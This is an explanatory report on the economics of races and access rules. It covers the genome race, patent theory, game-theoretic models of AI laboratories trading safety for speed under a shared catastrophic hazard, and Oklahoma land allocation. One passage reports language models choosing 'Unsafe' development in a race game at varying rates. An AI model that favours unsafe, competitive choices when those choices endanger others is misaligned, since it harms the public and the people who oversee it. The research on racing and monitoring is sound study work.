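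The publicly funded Human Genome Project began work in 1990 on sequencing the human genome, the complete sequence of a person's DNA, and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his backers formed Celera, a company that intended to sequence the genome in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public project declared the work complete in April 2003.

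*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) reports that many observers credit Celera's entry for the faster timetable. Sequencing machines had also improved greatly since 1990, so the race was probably not the only reason for the two years gained.

The public laboratories had already limited what Celera could gain from the race. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put every sequence online within 24 hours, whereas the earlier American policy had allowed six months. Anyone, including Celera, could use the public project's sequences for free, and Celera could charge only for what the public project had not yet reached.

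For those genes, Celera used contracts to control its data from 2001 to 2003. Academic scientists could use the data without charge for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a resulting product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same data would be free by 2003. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it". These payments are unusually direct evidence of how much users who could afford access valued getting the data two years earlier.

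Williams measured how much the contracts reduced later research. Of the 27,882 genes known when she wrote, Celera had controlled 1,682. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 scientific publications linking it to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

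That comparison alone could mislead, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams also followed the same genes before and after they became free, and compared genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with those it sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications about a gene did not predict which year it would become free, so the timing was close to random. She concluded that Celera's control had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Several years afterwards, scientists' knowledge of the genes freed in 2003 was still about a year behind their knowledge of those freed in 2002.

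Williams did not count the benefit of faster sequencing, but it can be roughly compared with the lost research. Celera controlled about 6 percent of genes, so a 30 percent reduction in research on those genes is a loss of just under 2 percent across the genome, if they would otherwise have received average attention. At 5 percent interest, a stream of benefits that starts a year sooner is worth about 5 percent more. Celera's entry would therefore have made up for the lost research if it brought the genome forward by between four and five months. On these figures the race looks worthwhile, though they leave out the money that two teams spent sequencing much of the same DNA.

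The public might have had the speed without the restrictions. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have been better than letting Celera control the data, and mentions a proposal for a government to buy out such rights and make the results free.

Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. Bhaven Sampat and Williams, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in patent examiners' leniency, which make the decision partly a matter of luck. They found that the patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. One possible reason is that a patent application must disclose the invention and define what its owner controls, which makes the invention easier to study and license. The genome evidence doesn't support a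 general rule that exclusive rights hold back later work, because the terms of the rights matter.

### Would earlier and broader rights stop the waste?

Barzel had suggested that a government could prevent premature invention by granting or auctioning the exclusive right to develop an idea. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, replied that patents already do this. An inventor can patent a version that barely works, and the patent may cover far better versions that others build later. By Kitch's dates, an inventor could have patented xerography, the process behind photocopiers, in 1937, but nobody sold a commercial product until 1950.

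Kitch compared such a patent with a mining claim in the American West. A prospector who found signs of ore could claim the ground before knowing whether a mine would pay, then dig without others tunnelling beside him. The owner of an early, broad patent can likewise coordinate further work. Other firms learn from the public record what somebody has already done, and have reason to make a deal with the owner before investing. Without patents, Kitch argued, a firm can explore an idea and fail in secret, so the next firm repeats its mistakes.

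The economists Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith objected in 1980 that early rights only move the race earlier, because firms then race to claim an invention rather than to finish it. In the timing example, a permanent right to build the project at the best moment would be worth about 10 today. If the right went to whoever claimed it first, equal rivals would be willing to spend up to 10 in total to get it, and five rivals in a Tullock contest would spend about 8. The project would still start on time, but the spending to win the right would have used up most of its value.

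Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, turned this objection into a defence. Firms that race to patent an invention sooner also make the patent expire sooner. An American patent now usually lasts 20 years from filing, so a firm that files five years before its product is ready has 15 years of exclusive sales. If competition forces it to file 15 years before, it has five, and customers get lower prices ten years earlier. Duffy likens this to competition for an exclusive franchise, in which rivals bid away much of the profit the winner could have made from its monopoly.

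His reply is persuasive for rights that expire on a fixed schedule. It does not apply to permanent prizes, such as land, because claiming them earlier does not make the owner's rights end earlier. It also fails if the patent expires before the owner can earn back the cost of development. Kitch dates the first patentable zip fastener to 1891 and the first commercial one to 1923, a gap far longer than the 17 years that American patents then lasted.

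How much the public owes to the particular firm that wins is also somewhat uncertain. An essay on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011) argues that most of the important inventions came from several people at nearly the same time. If a second inventor was a month behind, the winner brought the invention forward by only a month, however large its reward. The rivalry may still have made both of them faster.

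A patent office can adjust the race by changing how much a patent is worth and how far a firm must get before it receives one. In Yeltekin (2002), a planner chooses both together.

### Weighing earlier arrival against waste

An assessor needs to compare the race with what would probably have happened otherwise. Suppose five companies compete for a prize of 100 and together spend 80, as in the Tullock contest, while one company working alone would have spent 20 and finished two years later. The race costs an extra 60. If the product is worth a total of 40 a year to everyone, including its maker, having it two years earlier is worth 80, and the race produces a net gain of 20. If the race saved only one year, it would produce a net loss of 20.

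The prize of 100 determines how hard the companies compete, but this calculation does not count it as a benefit, because sales that one company takes from another are no gain to society and the maker's real contribution is already in the 40 a year. Spending that leaves something useful behind should not count as waste. A losing team may have trained scientists or published a method that others can use, though a team that failed in secret has usually left much less.

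A full estimate also includes other losses, such as the later research that Celera's contracts discouraged. Some have no obvious monetary value, like the loss of understanding that worried the Fields medallists. A shared hazard needs a separate estimate, because a small chance of a very large disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The least certain number is usually how much time the race saved, since nobody can observe how long development would have taken without it. The assessor can first calculate how much time the race would have to save for its benefit to equal its extra cost. In the example above, an extra cost of 60 divided by a benefit of 40 a year gives 18 months. People who know the technology can then judge whether the rivals are likely to be that much faster than a single developer.

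## Estimating the danger when racers share a hazard

When racers share a hazard, part of the harm risked by going faster falls on others, so each racer takes more risk than the group would choose together. How much more depends on how many racers there are, what they know about each other and how quickly they can respond. Economists have built several models of this problem for AI, most of them in 2026. These models start from an assumed level of danger, so they cannot measure the true chance of a disaster, but they show how racing changes it.

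### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

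Suppose that enmity is 1, that each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that no team knows any skill level, even its own. If *n* teams all choose care *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its care by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*, which adds *sd* to its expected payoff. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 1/*n*. The risk of disaster is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

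Now suppose every team knows every skill level. The second-best team would give up all its care to win, so the best team can take only as much care as its lead in skill. With two teams, the average lead is 1/3 and the average risk is 67 percent. With five, the lead is 1/6 and the risk is 83 percent. Knowledge raises the risk here because teams that know they are nearly equal in skill have the most reason to take less care. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who also found that enmity adds to the danger, and that the danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill.

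The weakest assumption is that each team chooses its level of care once and cannot react to the others. In the model, teams may learn how good their rivals are, but they never see a rival slow down, so they cannot slow down in return.

### More firms, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that share a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers. Each firm divides its part between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. When more firms share the same pool, each puts a larger fraction of its part into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and puts less into safety.

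Beyond a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI although its expected value is negative even for them. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster would cost it 400, and any firm's AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival builds it, the firm faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, for an expected value of −120, so it races. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would remove the pressure on each to keep up.

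AGI always arrives sooner when every firm has more resources. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but with more firms than that they make it more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore backfire in a small industry. The critical number depends on the values in the model, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how many laboratories to allow.

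The fixed pool is the weakest assumption. A new laboratory usually brings new investors and buys new chips, so it adds to the industry's resources instead of only dividing them.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a similar puzzle about states. Ordinary investment theory predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging the danger. Tan models their contest as a preemption game, in which waiting risks letting the other side move first.

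### When a firm would stop

In the models so far, firms choose once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide at every moment whether to continue. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

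A firm earns its current profit from then on if it stops. If it takes one more small step, its profit grows by some percentage, but it risks losing all future profit. So the firm should continue while its profit's growth rate is higher than the hazard rate, and stop when the two are equal.

In one of their examples, better technology enlarges a firm's market at a rate of 30 percent per period. If the firms are level, taking customers from the rival adds 50 percentage points, for a total rate of 0.8. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at 40 percent per period. The firms stop when 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*) = 0.8, which gives *t* = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 periods. If neither could take customers from the other, they would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, after about one period.

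By adding those extra periods, rivalry raises the chance of disaster from about 22 to 78 percent. The hazard rates up to time *t* add up to 0.5(*e*^(0.4*t*) − 1), which is 0.25 after one period and 1.5 after 3.5 periods. A total of *H* means a disaster with probability 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

The firms both stop after 3.5 periods because each can see what the other does. If one stops then, the other has no reason to continue, even though it could pull ahead. Both would be better off stopping after one period, but if one stopped that early, the other would see it and continue, to take its customers.

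### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag, so that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses customers and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average lag is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both firms may race until a disaster occurs.

The longest lag the firms can tolerate between one stopping and the other noticing depends on how much they could save by stopping. In another example, the hazard rate is a constant 1, so a race lasts one period on average before it ends in disaster. Income after a joint stop is worth ten times a firm's current profit per period, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times that profit. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile even if the rival has only a small chance of noticing in time. Racing forever is sustainable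 only if the average lag exceeds 15 periods. With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they wait for each other. When the lag is short, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to it.

That example assumes that each firm is sure its rival would stop if it had good reason to. Suppose instead that some firms never stop whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average lag of two periods, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these results:

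| Each firm's belief that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 percent | Both race until disaster |
| About 9 to 17 percent | Willing firms may stop together at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above about 17 percent | Racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm puts the chance at 50 percent, two willing firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of never stopping. These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme.

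Faster news about a rival can do harm when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three periods on average to arrive, the firms can stop together at an agreed time. If it takes one period, neither stops, because each would rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again once the average lag falls below about 0.6 periods. An authority that improves monitoring only a little may therefore prevent cooperation that would otherwise have been possible.

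The weakest assumption in this model is that stopping is permanent and removes all further danger. A laboratory can restart training, and the models it already has may remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that continues after everyone stops. In that case, firms face a high but steady hazard whether they stop or not, so it does not restrain the race. Only a hazard that grows with further progress gives them a reason to stop.

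### When rivals can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can change speed, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below the firms' top speed. A hazard exists only while the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does.

Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the hazard rate is constant once the firms get ahead of safety. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 2 per period, and its rival's progress lowers that profit by 1 per period.

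The firms' profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace. The firms therefore prefer racing together to pacing together if the hazard rate is below 0.5, the difference between the two growth rates.

If its rival will race no matter what, a leading firm that slows to the pace of safety gives up half the growth from its own progress, a loss of 1. When the hazard rate is above 1, even a brief period of safety outweighs that loss, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard rate is between 0.5 and 1, the firms face a trust dilemma, so they may either both keep to the pace of safety or both race.

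In general, the two thresholds are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, *α* is the gain from a firm's own progress and *β* is the loss from its rival's. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of top speed, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard rate of 0.6 would rule out permanent racing.

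A "low" hazard is low only from the firms' point of view. A rate of 0.4 means a 33 percent chance of disaster in one period, yet these firms would race because they count only their own lost profits. The public could have good reason to want pacing even when the firms do not. A late start can also lead a firm to race on when it would otherwise have paced, because if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much.

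Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. If rivals can see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, a cheating firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. With a hazard rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 per period, firms can sustain pacing if the lag between internal development and release is less than about 0.6 periods. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the lag must be below about 0.09 periods. A smaller danger makes cheating more attractive, so rivals need to find out about it sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten the lag. Anthropic's September offer of continuing access for evaluators would do this if rivals made the same offer and the evaluators could report what they saw.

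The model has only two firms, but its weakest assumption is that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real laboratories do much of this research themselves and could speed it up, or neglect it while they race. In the version with secrecy, an AI system also creates no danger until it is released, although laboratories already use unreleased systems as agents in their own work.

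### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models, in calendar time, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Slower capability research leaves more time to learn how to make the later, more dangerous models safe. A common rule sets one research share for all the laboratories to maximise their joint profits, allowing for the risk.

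| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
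| Three under a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The difference comes from how much safety each laboratory demands in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, laboratories accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. Each of three racing laboratories counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so even without a prize for speed it would demand a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The prize adds 7.5 points, because a laboratory that delays is more likely to lose customers to its two rivals. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

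These two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent if speed did not affect the prize, and to 33 percent if laboratories still competed for the prize but each had to count all the hazard from its own research.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and a judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan then assumed that the laboratories put half their compute into capability research and that the prize makes up half of what is at stake for them. The value of an early lead was not independently measured either, because Gan chose it so that racing laboratories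 would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model calculates how far they would slow down under other conditions.

If the model's input is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent, and racing laboratories demand about seven times as much safety for a month's delay, rather than 33 times. If the input is below about 12 percent, laboratories would not use half their compute for capability research, however valuable an early lead was. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates should be lower than the model's input because they do not assume development at full speed, but they show how much the result depends on a disputed number.

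The most important assumption is how much safety improves with time. In the main case, a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the hazard at every later level of capability. Gan chose this rate to match the forecasting group's judgement about the safety regime, and nobody has measured it. If the laboratories learned nothing during a delay, it would only lengthen their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The 69-month figure also requires them to stop capability research almost completely for more than five years. The comparison leaves out both what the public would lose by waiting for useful AI and any harm to the public beyond the laboratories' own losses.

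### Restraint by one laboratory

If only one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's research share, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for racing only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. The reduction is smaller because the other two are still competing with each other, and one careful laboratory cannot remove the danger they create.

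Commitments look more promising in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues at UChicago Harris, where rivals slow down when one firm can convince them that it will be more careful. Gan finds that the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway. When one laboratory slows a little, the others also slow a little if the prize is relatively large, but they speed up if it is small. A laboratory that hopes to lead by example therefore needs to know how much its rivals stand to gain by winning.

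Safety spending is also less effective while the race continues. When Gan requires all the laboratories in the model to raise their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they respond by putting the other 75 percent into capability research. The risk falls only to 54 percent, whereas under a common rule the same safety spending brings it to 4 percent. For the same reason, a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race in the model.

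### Would publishing everything end the race?

In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would win a prize by going faster. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so the laboratory would bear the whole danger it created instead of a third of it.

This helps explain what drives the race, but it is a poor guide to policy. A laboratory that publishes three months late has a three-month lead, and one that keeps its best findings private has a reason to race for more of them. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read the findings. It also treats the danger as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, so it omits people who might use published findings to cause harm. Someone would have to make every laboratory publish everything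 immediately, which may be as hard as enforcing a limit on speed.

### A race game played by people

All these models assume that firms work out the consequences of their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a small version of such a race. They analysed data from 338 participants in 172 pairs.

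Each participant played the role of a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were tied.

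A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn an average of about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

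The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and had expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices.

One reason may be that occasional unsafe play carried little risk, even in the group with the highest maximum risk. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

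After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who were level with their rival and had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

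The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead was associated with safer choices only among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for first-round choices. The researchers found all these patterns in an exploratory search, and the patterns do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. A new experiment could test for causation by having a computer randomly choose when a rival plays Unsafe.

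The game also left out the shared hazard. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people become more careful when their choices endanger a rival or bystander, or less careful because others share the harm.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven AI language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

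GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average, but players with similar averages can play very differently. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. GPT-5-nano used just three of them in 95 percent of its games. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead.

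The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it the consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, but chance could explain the difference. Larger models may follow the game much better, but until each one is tested, its choices may reflect the wording of the prompt, including the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", as much as any strategy.

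For these reasons, language models are not good substitutes for people in such experiments. The results are more relevant to what AI agents might do if companies let them make competitive decisions, and they suggest that the choice of model could matter a great deal.

### From games to firms

A game can show that a pattern of behaviour is possible under known rules, but not how common it is among AI laboratories, which have boards, investors, lawyers and safety staff, and which make decisions over months with far more at stake.

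If laboratories respond to each other as the players in the experiment did, they will probably shorten their safety tests after a rival releases a strong model or cuts its own tests. An ordering body could check this by requiring laboratories to record when they began and finished testing each model, and what they knew about their rivals at the time. It would have to allow for other causes, since the arrival of new chips may lead two laboratories to speed up at the same time.

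The same records could supply the detection lag, which is assumed to be known in the theoretical models. For each AI system, the ordering body would compare the date when a laboratory first used it internally with the date when rivals learned what it could do. The hazard is much harder to observe, because the disaster in the theoretical models can happen only once. Estimates of it will rest on expert judgement, tests of what AI systems can do and smaller accidents, so a body that uses the theoretical models should try several values for the hazard and see whether its decision changes.

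## Choosing a rule for who gets access

An allocation rule is a method for choosing among claimants. It also shapes what people do beforehand, because they will spend money and effort on whatever the rule rewards. For example, claimants buy horses if the fastest win and hire lawyers if the most persuasive win.

### What the winners receive

The ordering body first has to define what it is handing out. It may be a place (such as a plot of land), a quantity (a share of the halibut catch), a period (a night on a telescope) or a permitted use (broadcasting television). Many permits combine these. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) points out that an American radio licence lets its holder use certain frequencies with certain equipment for a certain service. A television station could not stop broadcasting and use its frequencies for mobile phones, even if that use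 had become far more valuable.

A badly chosen unit can do harm for a long time. In the early nineteenth century, Georgia gave away land by lottery in parcels whose size varied by region. Bleakley and Ferrie found that original parcel size predicted farm size almost one for one for the next 50 to 80 years, and that the effect took 150 years to disappear. They estimate that badly sized parcels lowered land value by 20 percent in the late nineteenth century. Owners were free to trade, but resizing farms across a whole district meant coordinating many neighbours.

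### Six rules compared

| Rule | What it rewards | What rivals spend on | Who tends to win | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come | Speed | Travel, waiting, faster equipment | People who are nearby, quick or tipped off | Wasted effort and early starts |
| First come with a duty to use | Speed, then activity | Arriving early and doing enough to keep the claim | People who can start at once | Premature or token use |
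| Hearing on merit | A good case under the stated criteria | Lawyers, consultants and lobbying | Experienced and well-connected applicants | Delay and favouritism |
| Lottery | Luck | Entries | Anyone, including people who only want to resell | A flood of speculative entries |
| Auction | Willingness and ability to pay | Bids, which go to the seller | Those who expect the most profit and can raise the money | Collusion, default and too few bidders |
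| Equal quota | Being on the list | Getting onto the list | Everyone on it | Shares that are too small or lie idle |

The US Homestead Act of 1862 is the best-known example of a first-come rule with a duty to use the land. As Mattheis and Raz explain in *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, a settler could claim up to 160 acres of federal land and own it free of charge after living on it and farming it for five years. The duty discouraged people from claiming land just to sell it. But it also made them start farming as soon as they claimed it, which Barzel's timing argument suggests was often too soon.

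### Ten permits and a hundred claimants

Suppose 100 people want ten permits, and each permit is worth 1,000 to whoever holds it. The permits are worth 10,000 altogether.

If the body gives access worth 1,000 each to the first ten people in a queue, the eleventh person will come earlier each time, as long as the time spent waiting is worth less than 1,000. People stop arriving earlier when each of the ten winners spends about 1,000 worth of time in the queue. Together the winners have then used up the full 10,000 that access was worth, and nobody else has gained anything. A race has the same effect if rivals spend the 10,000 on speed.

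Rivals waste less when they are unequal, as in Barzel's model. If ten of the claimants had time worth half as much as everyone else's, they could each outlast the others by spending time worth 500, and the queue would waste 5,000 in total.

In a lottery limited to the 100 claimants, filling in a form might cost each of them 5, or 500 in total, a small fraction of the permits' combined value of 10,000. But if the lottery is open to everyone and permits can be resold, people with no use for a permit will enter too, because a one-in-ten chance of winning 1,000 is worth 100 and the form costs only 5. Entering remains worthwhile until there are 2,000 entries, when each chance is worth 5. The forms then cost 10,000 in total, as much as the queue wasted.

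A fee can prevent most of this. If each entrant also pays the government 45, the total cost of entering is 50 and entries stop at 200. The forms then use up 1,000, and the public receives 9,000.

An auction turns nearly all of the bidders' spending into payment to the public. Suppose the ten highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid. With 100 equal bidders, the price rises to about 1,000, so the public receives about 10,000 and the only waste is the cost of preparing bids.

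A hearing shifts applicants' effort to persuasion. If the applicants form ten groups of ten and each group competes for one permit, Tullock's formula predicts that each applicant will spend 90, for a total of 9,000. Some of that may pay for evidence that helps the deciding body choose well.

Dividing the permits equally would give each claimant a tenth of a permit, worth 100 if a permit can be divided. Equal division costs almost nothing if the list of claimants is already fixed. If only a whole permit is useful, the claimants have to trade their tenths before anyone can use a permit.

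### When a permit is worth more to some than to others

Now suppose 10 of the claimants could earn 1,000 from a permit, but the other 90 could earn only 400. Then it matters who wins, as well as how much the contest costs.

A lottery would on average give one of the ten permits to the ten better users and nine to the rest, so the permits would produce 4,600 instead of 10,000. If the winners can resell easily, the permits will end up with the better users, but the sellers will keep part of the gain.

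In the auction, the ten better users would win at a price of about 400. The permits would produce the full 10,000, but the public would receive only 4,000 of it. The same ten could win in a queue, since they would be willing to wait slightly longer than the others, but the waiting would waste time worth 4,000. If the better users were also the busiest people, a queue would give permits to the wrong applicants. Officials at a hearing could also choose the ten, if they could distinguish them from 90 others who had every reason to look equally good.

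Kwerel and Strack (2001), two staff members of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argue in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that resale does not fully correct a poor initial assignment of licences. A company that needs many licences may have to buy them from many owners, any of whom can hold out for a higher price, and the negotiations can take years.

A high bid is evidence of expected profit, which may differ from public benefit. A rural clinic might save lives with a permit but be outbid by an advertising company. Kwerel and Strack reply that the bidder with the best business plan will be able to borrow, and report that small businesses won licences in 22 of the FCC's first 27 auctions outside broadcasting. This argument works better for small firms than for clinics, because lenders care about what the borrower will earn, and most of a clinic's benefit goes to its patients. If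 such uses matter, a government can set permits aside for them or subsidise their bids.

### Oklahoma: from a race to a lottery

Oklahoma allows an unusually close comparison of access rules, because the US government opened neighbouring areas to settlers under different rules within a few years of each other. The land came from Native American nations, many of which the government had earlier forced to move there.

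At noon on 22 April 1889, about 1.9 million acres opened to settlers, enough for roughly 12,000 farms at the permitted 160 acres each. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* puts the number of people in the race at about 50,000. Land records suggest that popular accounts greatly exaggerated the crowds at this and later openings. Reporters tended to write from the new towns, where crowding was worst. After the 1892 run, about four-fifths of the land offered was still unclaimed. Settlers competed hardest for the best farms and town lots.

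Officials made some effort to keep the race fair. According to the Oklahoma Historical Society, special trains could go no faster than a horse. Early entry was harder to control. The law barred anyone who should "enter upon and occupy" the land before the opening from ever claiming any of it, but many people slipped in beforehand and hid. Others were there lawfully as railway or government workers. *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma* (Chapman, 1957) cites a report by two federal land inspectors that about 300 people, including deputy marshals and land officials, were in and around the town of Guthrie before noon. One of the inspectors saw men finish surveying the town before 11 a.m. A man who had entered early filed the first sworn statement denying it. The law did not make clear whether people who were there lawfully had "occupied" the land, and settlers took disputes over the wording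 to the highest court.

Settlers had claimed more than 11,000 farms by nightfall on the first day, according to the History Channel's *What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush*, and about 5,000 claims were in dispute by 1892. In some disputes both claimants had acted in good faith, since two people could reach the same plot from opposite sides of a hill without seeing each other.

For the 1901 opening, the government replaced the race with a lottery for 13,000 farms of 160 acres. According to Kevin Cook's account for HistoryNet, people had to register in person at one of two places, and 135,416 registered at El Reno and about 29,000 at Fort Sill, nearly 13 applicants for each farm. Clerks alphabetized the names to catch anyone who had registered twice, sealed them in envelopes, and put the envelopes in two large revolving boxes, one for each land district. Youths too young to register drew the envelopes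 in front of a crowd of about 30,000.

The draw decided the order in which people could choose a farm. The first person drawn for the southern district could choose land next to the future town of Lawton, expected to be worth $20,000 to $40,000, while the last winners took what was left. Officials auctioned the town lots because armed settlers had taken the best ones at earlier openings.

The draw was orderly, and about 151,000 people went home without land. It did not end every dispute. One winner went to fetch his family and returned to find a stranger on his claim. The draw was also expensive for applicants. People had camped at the border for more than a year, and crowds filled El Reno in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. If the average applicant spent $20 on fares, food and lost wages, the applicants together spent about $250 for each farm the government gave away. Registration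 by post would have cut that cost but made false entries easier.

*The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compared races and lotteries using an economic model and evidence from Oklahoma. It concluded that both had used up some, if not all, of what settlers gained from free land, though the real costs of the two methods differed. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) examined the timing and location of more than 73,000 claims. Settlers moved faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, as one would expect if the effort to arrive first was using up the land's value.

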